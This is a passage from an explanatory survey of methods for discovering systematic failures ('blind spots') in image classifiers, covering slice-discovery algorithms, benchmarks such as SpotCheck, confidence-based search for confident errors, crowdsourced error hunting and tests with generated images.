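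PlaneSpot then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the right answer multiplied by 0.025. A plain sign at (0.20, 0.55) with a confidence of 0.98 becomes (0.20, 0.55, 0.0245), and a sign with a sticker at (0.82, 0.31) with a confidence of 0.04 becomes (0.82, 0.31, 0.001). Even at this small scale, the third coordinate raised the share of blind spots found from 57% to 95% when Plumb and colleagues tuned the method.

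To group the points, PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. More clouds always fit the data better, so the algorithm chooses their number by minimising the Bayesian information criterion

BIC = m · ln n − 2 · ln L

where n is the number of images, m is the number of adjustable values in the mixture, and L is the likelihood of the data under the mixture. The first term penalises extra clouds.

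Finally, PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. For the 200 stop signs, the result might look like this.

| What the images show | Images | Errors | Error rate | Rate × errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with stickers | 12 | 9 | 75% | 6.75 |
| Signs at dusk | 28 | 7 | 25% | 1.75 |
| Plain signs by day | 160 | 2 | 1.25% | 0.025 |

Ranking by error rate alone could put a cluster of two misread images at the top, while ranking by the number of errors alone would favour large clusters. PlaneSpot returns three sets of images without the descriptions in the left-hand column, so the developer has to look through the images and notice the stickers. With the German benchmark, the developer should also check that a cluster isn't just one sign filmed many times.

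### How other algorithms differ

A Gaussian mixture assigns every image to some cluster. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, instead looks for one region in which the model does badly. It uses the network's own vectors without flattening them, and gives the image with vector x_i the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ · ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes the region narrower. An image at the centre has weight 1, and distant images have weight 0. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss, Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, as high as possible. Left to itself, it would shrink the region to the single worst image, so the weights have to add up to at least a chosen minimum, such as 2% of the images. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and starts again.

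When d'Eon and colleagues tried Spotlight on a language model that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish. The model had learned only from English and consistently labelled Spanish reviews negative. A list of the worst errors did not reveal this, because it consisted almost entirely of reviews with wrong labels, such as a complaint about a CD that the reviewer had given a high star rating. Spotlight had less of an advantage on chest X-rays, because the images it picked out, which had a printed "R" at the side, were also easy to spot in the list of worst errors.

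GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the images of each class separately. Its main purpose is to repair the classifier, so it treats the clusters as subclasses and retrains the classifier to do well on the worst of them. This raised accuracy on the worst true subclass by up to 22 percentage points. Like PlaneSpot, it can't find a blind spot that spans several classes, such as trouble with every kind of sign in snow.

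The Barlow method, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), takes its features from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. A decision tree splits the images by whether a feature's value is above or below a threshold, and each final branch is a candidate slice. For the top-ranked branch, Barlow displays heat maps, the images that activate the feature most strongly, and a random selection of the classifier's failures.

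Domino, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, uses CLIP, which gives pictures and phrases vectors in the same space. It also fits a Gaussian mixture, but one that takes the correct label y and the classifier's answer ŷ into account. The likelihood of image i, with vector z_i, is

Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

where S_j is the j-th slice. A large γ favours slices with one kind of mistake, such as "stop" read as "speed limit", and a small γ favours slices whose images look alike.

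Domino can also describe a slice in words. It subtracts the average vector of the class from the average vector of the slice, then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose vector best matches the difference. For stop signs with stickers, the subtraction should remove most of "stop sign" and leave something close to "sticker".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, its top description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness. But when the cause was a misleading correlation, simply grouping the images by correct label and predicted label, without clustering, worked better than Domino's mixture model.

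### A test with every blind spot known

A classifier trained on real photographs has an unknown number of blind spots, so nobody can say what share of them a method has found. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, a test that uses computer-drawn pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The classifier has to tell whether a picture contains a square. Objects can be blue or orange, normal-sized or small, and plain or striped, so a blind spot might be "small orange squares next to striped circles". The researchers created each blind spot by mislabelling all the training images that matched it.

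The experiments also tested milder ways of planting blind spots. With half of the labels in each blind spot wrong, the classifier learned all the intended blind spots in 36 of 50 trials, and with 30% wrong it did so in only five. Leaving a blind spot's images out of the training set never produced the intended blind spot, because the classifier handled the missing combinations about as well as the rest. SpotCheck is therefore a more direct test for planted blind spots than for those that arise from missing data.

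To score a method, let Ψ be a true blind spot and Ψ̂ a slice that the method returns. The slice belongs to the blind spot if

|Ψ̂ ∩ Ψ| / |Ψ̂| ≥ 0.8

which means that at least 80% of its images come from the blind spot. The method has found the blind spot if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. A method that returns "stickers by day" and "stickers by night" separately thus still gets credit for finding "stickers". The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots that the method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no true blind spot.

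Plumb and colleagues applied four methods to 100 classifiers with one to three blind spots each. They then repeated the test with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For example, a classifier might detect animals but have "zebras" or "elephants with people" as blind spots. Because real photographs are harder, they lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawn pictures | False discovery rate, drawn pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
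|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rate leaves out classifiers for which a method found nothing, which probably makes Barlow look better than it is. There is no such rate for photographs, because an unexpected slice might be a natural blind spot nobody knew about. The last column covers 65 of the 90 classifiers, because the other 25 did not learn all the intended blind spots.

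Even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the looser thresholds. These were large weaknesses, because the researchers kept only classifiers whose detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each blind spot than outside it. Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP, whose training images probably resembled photographs more than drawn squares and circles.

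Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot themselves, so its first place deserves some caution, although they tuned all four methods on the same 20 additional classifiers. That tuning required knowing the true blind spots, which a developer with an ordinary classifier doesn't know. Tuning Barlow to allow deeper decision trees raised its discovery rate on those 20 classifiers from 7% to 48%.

### Why several blind spots, or narrow ones, are harder to find

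All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them. Much of the trouble came from merging, in which a method puts images from two blind spots into one cluster. If a classifier fails on stop signs with stickers and on stop signs in snow, a cluster that merges the two has a high error rate but no common feature for the developer to notice. In the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, an average of 57% of the images were in merged clusters, and another 42% were in clusters with too many images from outside any blind spot.

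Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten classifiers with the most merging. On eight of the maps, they could easily see separate blind spots. So the vectors contained the information needed to separate them, but the clustering step did not use it. A person looking at the map might have grouped the errors better.

Narrow blind spots are harder to find mainly because they contain fewer images. In SpotCheck, each feature randomly takes one of two values, so each feature added to a blind spot's definition roughly halves the number of images that fit. A blind spot defined by seven features contains about a quarter as many images as one defined by five, and a larger cluster can easily absorb it. A backdoor triggered only by a yellow square on a stop sign is narrow in the same way.

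Spotlight did not follow this pattern, because its success with narrow blind spots depended on the minimum size of its region. Two settings with the same overall discovery rate did very differently on broad and narrow blind spots. There may be no single setting that finds all of a classifier's blind spots.

In the experiments on photographs, the more blind spots the researchers tried to plant, the less likely the classifier was to learn the narrow ones. This mixed up the effects of the blind spots' number and breadth. The researchers ran further experiments in which they varied one and kept the other fixed, and both effects remained.

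### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

SpotCheck compares sets of images, but a developer usually has to describe a weakness in words before acting on it. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people can write such descriptions. They trained an ordinary network on COCO without planting any blind spots, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices of images, and another 20 "slices" were randomly chosen errors.

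Fifteen students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the network's errors marked and described the group they thought the network did badly on. This gave 180 hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers checked each hypothesis on a new sample of images that fitted the description. CLIP ranked the test images by their similarity to the description, and the researchers went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They used CLIP to choose both sets because it tends to pick clear, typical views. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of CLIP's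 top 100 images but in only 58% of all the broccoli images.

For 44 of the 180 hypotheses, the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images. Among the other 136, 35% of the hypotheses for random errors proved correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Domino may have had a slight advantage, because both Domino and the check relied on CLIP. The sample also came from the same test set as the slices, so it could include some of the errors the hypothesis was based on. That would make all the hypotheses look somewhat better than they were.

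The number of images that matched a student's description was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06), although researchers had often judged slices by whether the images seemed to have something in common. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all those based on the two algorithms. Both algorithms did well at finding images with something in common, with about 13 matches on average, compared with about nine for random errors.

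A coherent slice can still be misleading, because the algorithms tend to select errors and may leave out inputs from the same group that the classifier labelled correctly, as in the example of zebras with people. They can return a slice of misclassified stop signs in snow even if snow makes no difference to the classifier.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students saw each slice. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and all different for 30%.

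### Tracing errors to named concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model as the classifier. The model first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list, such as "red", "octagonal" or "snow", is present, and then computes the label from those estimates alone. A wrong label must therefore come from a wrong estimate or from combining correct estimates badly.

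CB-SLICE looks only at the images that the model got wrong. For each concept i, it calculates how much the model's answer would change if someone set that concept to absent or present:

T_i = (1 − c_i) · KL(y_(i=0) ‖ y) + c_i · KL(y_(i=1) ‖ y)

Here c_i is the estimated probability that the concept is present, y is the model's original label probabilities, and y_(i=0) and y_(i=1) are the label probabilities after the change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The algorithm keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class and groups the errors by the model's estimates for those concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

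In one example, the model mistook some land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE traced this to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly detected. About 94% of the images with that label show water birds. A watery background alone could not explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

Konforti and colleagues compared methods by their precision at 10. For each known weak slice, this is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belong to the slice. HiBug2, one of these methods, searches for combinations of descriptive tags associated with many errors. These are the results for models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards.

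| Data set | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water bird) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (male or female face) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum (sum of two digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In all four data sets, CB-SLICE had an advantage because the list of concepts included the features that defined the weak slices, such as the background behind a bird. To find a weakness with stickers this way, someone would have to add "sticker" to the list and label training images for it. The method also requires a concept bottleneck model, so a developer with an ordinary classifier has to train another model first.

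### Adding medical reports and records

Hospitals usually have a written report and technical records for each X-ray. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use both. A model trained on medical images and text turns each source into a vector, and the method joins the vectors end to end before clustering.

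To test this, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with three kinds of planted weakness. One classifier learned to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a pneumothorax. Another was trained on very few side-view X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. For the third, they flipped 30% of the labels on front-view X-rays with abnormal findings. The table gives the precision at 10, averaged over 100 repetitions. The bottom row gives the share of all errors that had the relevant feature, without any slicing.

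| Information used | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Records | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and records | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No slicing | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Using all the information never gave the best results. Records alone worked best for the rare side view, but a developer could have found that weakness by comparing error rates across views, since the records include the view. Wrong labels were the hardest case, and only three of the seven combinations that the researchers tried did better than no slicing. The affected patients made up 20% of each test set of 300, and results improved when the researchers raised that share to 30%.

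The method explains a slice by listing words that are more common in the text for misclassified patients than for correctly classified ones. It found "tube" and "line" for the device slice, "lateral" for the side-view slice, and "portable" for the wrong-label slice. "Portable" was a good clue because portable machines take front-view X-rays.

### Objects within a street scene

A detector may find most of the objects in a street photograph but miss one. If an algorithm marks the whole image as an error, it may group images by features unrelated to the missed object. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) therefore groups individual objects, and it starts from hypotheses instead of clusters. A language model lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds more after reading descriptions of some of the images.

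A vision-language model then judges whether each object meets each condition. From its scores z_yes and z_no for the two possible answers, GH-ESD calculates

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as c rises. It measures this by the steepest rise within any short stretch of c above 0.5. Picking the steepest stretch could reward chance fluctuations, but a version with a significance test worked about equally well.

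Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 street scenes, everyday photographs and pictures of faces. Three researchers defined 21 weak slices for object detection, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and another 21 for outlining objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also gave people only 102 hypotheses to read, while HiBug2 gave them 3,666 combinations of tags.

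Most of this success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses drawn from that knowledge alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on descriptions of the images. The benchmark also lacks the scattered errors that make weaknesses hard to see in real data, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' answers with correct ones everywhere outside the defined slices.

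Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method on the same data set. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72. This may be partly because Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, in which land birds on water are rare. The official validation set does not have this imbalance.

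### Slices that the data lack

No method can find a slice by grouping data that contain no examples of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data's coverage limits all slice discovery. D'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight can reveal systematic errors but can't prove that a model has none.

GH-ESD goes a little further than the others, because a language model can suggest a condition that hardly appears in the data. It still needs examples to test the suggestion. For instance, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether cars largely hidden by trees were a real weakness, because their images showed too few such cars. A tester could look for new pictures to settle a hypothesis like this.

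## How can testers reach unusual inputs that the test set lacks?

Cars and hospitals record far more pictures than anyone can label, and some of those pictures probably show the cases that a test set lacks. Testers who can label only a few hundred have to choose which ones. The classifier's confidence is the easiest guide to get, because it comes with every answer.

### Confidence and calibration

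A neural network usually converts its scores z_k to probabilities, one for each label k:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of correct answers, so that for every level of confidence c

P(f(x) = y | confidence = c) = c

If a calibrated sign classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 70%, it mislabels about 300 of them. A tester who labels the images with the lowest confidence first will find many errors. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, call these low-confidence images known unknowns. Unknown unknowns are errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, so this tester reaches them last.

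Calibration doesn't rule out unknown unknowns, because it is an average too. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 signs with 99% confidence and gets 9,900 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. If ten of the signs have stickers, all ten could still be among the 100 errors, even though the classifier was 99% confident about each one.

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini describe a classifier that had learned only zebras, birds and trains. It labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The backdoored detector was also very confident about the stop sign with the Post-it note.

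### Unfamiliar inputs and accuracy without labels

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, for example by its distance from the nearest training image, and flags it if the difference is too large. Many of these detectors are designed to catch inputs for which no label is right. *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* (Warden, 2018) describes a classifier that labelled a plate as a toilet because it had no category for plates and its closest category for a white circular object was "toilet".

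A stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign, so a detector meant to flag new classes should arguably let it through. The picture may also be too similar to other stop signs for a detector to flag it by its distance from the training data. Even when a detector flags an unusual sign, the classifier may have classified it correctly, so a person still has to check the answer.

Other methods predict a model's accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten of them in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled images to find a confidence threshold such that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. It then predicts that the model's accuracy on new images will equal the share of them above that threshold. Another method, Agreement, bases its prediction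 on how often different models give the same answer.

For each data set, the researchers ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They counted a method as effective if ρ was above 0.7.

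| New images | ρ for ATC | ρ for Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Waterbirds, worst subgroup | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

In the last three data sets, the label is correlated with another feature that models can use as a shortcut. In CelebA, for example, nearly all the blond people in the training images are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence makes the methods less reliable. To test whether any subgroup would cause the same problem, they split the art-style collection PACS by type of object. The five methods they tried on it had an average ρ of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the object. This supports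 the idea that shortcuts cause the problem, although PACS also differs from the other three collections in other ways.

Even if ρ were perfect, a tester would learn only the correct order of the models, not which images the chosen model gets wrong.

### Searching a pool of confident answers

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding errors among a classifier's confident answers. The method needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and a person who can supply a limited number of true labels.

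The tester first picks a critical label, one that is harmful to assign by mistake. For a sign classifier this could be "speed limit", since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign will drive on. The search covers every image in the pool that the classifier gives this label with confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments.

Next, an algorithm divides these images into groups that it can describe. It starts from a long list of candidate descriptions, each a combination of conditions such as "white patch present and black digits absent". Each description q has a cost

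g(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

Here g₁ measures how much the images that fit the description differ from one another, and g₂ measures how much they differ from the other groups. The terms g₃ and g₄ measure the same differences in confidence scores, g₅ counts the conditions, and the λs are adjustable weights. The algorithm keeps picking the description that covers the most ungrouped images relative to the formula's value, until every image belongs to a group. It can't use errors to form groups, as methods that cluster labelled errors do, because nobody yet knows which images are errors.

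In the last step, the algorithm chooses which group to take the next image from for labeling. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must divide coins between slot machines that have paid out and barely tried ones that might pay more. Here each group is a machine, and a payout is a confident error by the classifier. In the image experiment, each label subtracted 0.2 from the algorithm's score and each error added 1, so the algorithm gained 0.8 for each error it found and lost 0.2 for each image the classifier got right.

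The algorithm labels one image from each group and after that always chooses the group with the highest value of

ū_i + √(2 ln N / n_i)

where ū_i is the average score from group i so far, n_i is the number of labels spent on it, and N is the number spent on all groups. The second term is large for groups with few labels.

Suppose the classifier got six of ten labeled images wrong in group A and neither of two in group B. A's average is 0.4 and B's is −0.2, but adding the second term brings A to 1.10 and B to 1.38, so the next image to be labeled comes from B. If the classifier got that image right too, A leads again, 1.12 to 1.11.

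A group eventually runs out of images, unlike a slot machine, which can pay out indefinitely. The algorithm therefore gives old results less weight as a group shrinks. A result from when the group had 100 unlabelled images counts half as much once only 50 remain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They used half for training but kept only the black dogs and the cats that were not black, so that the classifier would learn to go by colour. They then looked for errors among the images in the other half that the classifier confidently labelled "cat", and could check the true labels of 20% of them. They measured each method's regret, the difference between its score and that of a policy that always picks the best group. The bandit had lower regret than choosing images at random or starting with those the classifier was least confident about. It also had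 lower regret than two methods that searched for the images farthest from the training data, even though only those methods had access to that data.

The algorithm used few labels on a group of white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. It used many on brown dogs and on white chihuahuas, until no chihuahuas were left.

These blind spots were very large because the researchers had removed every dog that was not black. The method also assumes that confident errors occur in clumps and that the available features can describe those clumps. If the features don't reflect the presence of a sticker, the stickered signs will be spread over all the groups, and the bandit will find them no faster than random search.

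### Many errors or many kinds of error?

Under this scoring rule, ten misread signs with the same sticker score the same as ten with different problems. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that a search scored this way gives a poor picture of a classifier's weaknesses. A bandit tends to return to where it found its first errors. In their cat-and-dog experiment, most of the first five errors from the best bandit policy were tabby cats with the same markings, close to a cage.

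They propose valuing a set of errors by how much of the pool it covers:

U = Σ_x c_x · max_(q∈S) sim(x, q)

The sum runs over all the images x in the pool, c_x is the classifier's confidence on x, and S is the set of errors found so far. The similarity sim(x, q) is close to 1 if x closely resembles the error q and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Only the most similar error counts for each image, so a second error very similar to the first adds almost nothing to the sum.

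Their search uses its current estimate of how common errors are in each cluster to choose the image with the highest expected gain in U, labels that image, and then updates the estimate. On four data sets, it scored 24 to 46% higher than the bandit. Its score was 48 to 74% of that of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance.

By this measure, the bandit did worse even than starting with the images the classifier was least confident about. That is unsurprising, because Lakkaraju and colleagues designed it for a different goal. Still, the objection seems right for a tester who wants to know what is wrong with a classifier, since they learn very little from the eleventh photograph of the same sticker.

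However, coverage undervalues errors on rare inputs. An error scores higher if many images in the pool resemble it, as Bansal and Weld intended. A misread sign with an unusual sticker resembles few of those images, so it scores low however dangerous the mistake is.

Han and colleagues point out that searches of this kind can also miss errors scattered outside the most promising groups. They instead compare how the classifier and people judge similarity. People describe each picture in words, and the method checks whether pictures with similar descriptions also have similar features in the classifier. The researchers treat the largest disagreements as suspected errors. For example, people would describe a stop sign with a sticker much as they describe other stop signs, but a backdoored network's features might place it among the speed limit signs. The method requires descriptions of every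 image in the test pool, which the researchers took from a collection that already had five per image.

### Paying people to beat the machine

People can also look for failures outside any fixed pool of inputs. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this with a classifier that helps advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain it. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a tester who checks random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

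The researchers instead paid people on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error. They had to wait minutes or hours for other people to check their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the researchers started showing workers the classifier's answer instantly, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

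The researchers then split the game into two tasks, one for missed hate speech and one for false alarms, and tied the payment to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for an error made with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for less confident errors. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence. For hate speech, they found errors in 9% of the pages, compared with 27% of the players' submissions. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. These rates don't fairly compare effort, because they leave out the pages that players looked at and decided not to submit. The severity of the errors is a better comparison. In a quarter of the errors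 that players found, the classifier was completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, while most of the errors in the comparison sample were near misses.

Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the pages that had fooled the old one, to check whether the players had just collected unrelated oddities. The new model learned to tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, so the errors had something in common. But it did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the pages the players had found, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

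*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses simple rules to guide people's search for a classifier's errors. An algorithm derives rules that approximate the classifier's confident answers, and people then look for examples that break them. If the rule were "red octagon means stop sign", someone might submit a red octagonal advertisement.

### A public hunt through nine million photographs

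New photographs are harder to supply than web pages, so CATS4ML, a 2021 challenge run by Google researchers, had people search an existing collection of about nine million images. Participants looked for unaltered pictures that people could label reliably but that models would get wrong. They scored if human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models. The instructions suggested, for example, searching for "muffin" and looking through the results for pictures without a muffin.

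In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), just ten people submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs. The researchers removed duplicates and invalid entries and analysed the remaining 10,668. They had 19 people judge whether each label fitted its image, and showed most of the images to another 14. They classed a pair as ambiguous if fewer than two thirds agreed on "yes" or "no".

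This happened with 38.5% of the pairs. For instance, people disagreed about whether "bird" fits a painting of a bird or a roast chicken. Asking whether a machine's answer was correct, instead of whether the label was in the image, changed the verdict for 35.8% of the pairs tested both ways. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and only 15 pairs switched between "yes" and "no". An ambiguous picture has no clear correct label, so a model's answer to it isn't evidence of a blind spot.

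At least one of six image classifiers misclassified about 73% of the 6,564 clear cases that remained, and all six misclassified 710. Raters most often attributed the failures on these 710 images to visual similarity, as when a bat looks like a bird (55%), followed by unusual depictions (33%) and misleading backgrounds (30%). They could give more than one reason. All six classifiers were variants of one design, so a different kind of model might not misclassify the same images.

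Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* that test sets built this way contain too many hard cases to show how a model behaves on the original mix of inputs.

### Making the inputs to order

Testers who suspect that stickers cause errors can put some on a stop sign and photograph it. Working through a written list of such cases, including snow, glare and leaves, is probably the most direct way to test for known hazards. For text classifiers, people write sentence templates such as "The food was not ___" and fill the gap with many words. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, note that templates depend on human creativity and are hard to scale.

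A simulator can produce thousands of scenes with labels that are correct by construction. However, the classifier may react to the artificial look of the pictures, as may have happened in Sielemann and colleagues' tests. Testers can reduce this risk by rendering the same scene with and without a sticker. Both pictures are equally artificial, so a different answer must come from the sticker, although the sticker might not have the same effect in a real photograph.

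Image generators, which draw a picture from a written description, remove the need to model each scene by hand. Wiles and colleagues used one to look for failures without deciding beforehand what to test. They started with a plain request, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and ran the resulting pictures through ResNet-50. A second model wrote captions for the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. They then generated new pictures from each caption and checked whether failures had become more common. In their notation, they were looking for a caption z for which

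P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

Finally, they shortened the caption to find the part that mattered. They counted only serious mistakes, not confusion between two closely related animals.

| Picture requested | Serious errors | One particular error |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard, 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | bee, 0.0014% |
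| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chain-link fence, 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chain-link fence, 1.73% |

The researchers made 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to collect the 20 that ResNet-50 labelled "snow leopard". An ordinary test set would almost certainly miss an error that rare. But even the worst caption in the study led to serious errors only about 6% of the time, so these weaknesses are mild compared with a backdoor.

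### Testing one feature at a time

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated more of the search. A language model suggests a feature that a classifier may depend on, generates or edits pictures to change that feature, and records how the classifier's score changes. It then tests its conclusion on new pictures with and without the feature. If the scores for the two sets are too close, it looks for a better explanation. The process usually stopped after two to four rounds.

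To measure how well this works, the researchers built 130 recognition models, each with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops unless the background is a beach. A second language model compared the system's descriptions with those of three simpler methods. For strong dependences, it judged the system's description closer to the truth 59 to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

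Ten further models each depended on two features. In five of them, the score stayed high only if both features were present, and the system identified both in 80% of cases. In the other five, either feature was enough, and the system identified both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but the second result suggests that a developer should keep looking after such a system reports one weakness.

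The 130 models were artificial, since each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered its score. Li and colleagues also tried the system on ordinary models, where it found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk gets a lower score, though not necessarily one low enough for the detector to miss them.

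### Are generated pictures realistic and correctly labelled?

Some of the recorded errors may be the generator's rather than the classifier's. A generated picture of a crayfish in a net might contain no crayfish, and then "chain-link fence" would be a reasonable answer. Wiles and colleagues estimated that their generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous requests, which is higher than ResNet-50's error rate on any of the three plain requests. The risk is greater with complicated requests. For example, a request for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible salt shaker.

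The researchers repeated the test with two other generators. With DALL·E 2, ResNet-50 labelled none of 30 plain flies and nine of 30 flies on flowers as bees, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. They also collected 30 real photographs for each description from Google's image search. The number of flies labelled as bees rose from zero to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of crayfish labelled as fences rose from zero to four when they were in nets. The photograph samples are too small to be strong evidence on their own. If nets made no difference, a split as uneven as zero and four would still occur about 11% of the time.

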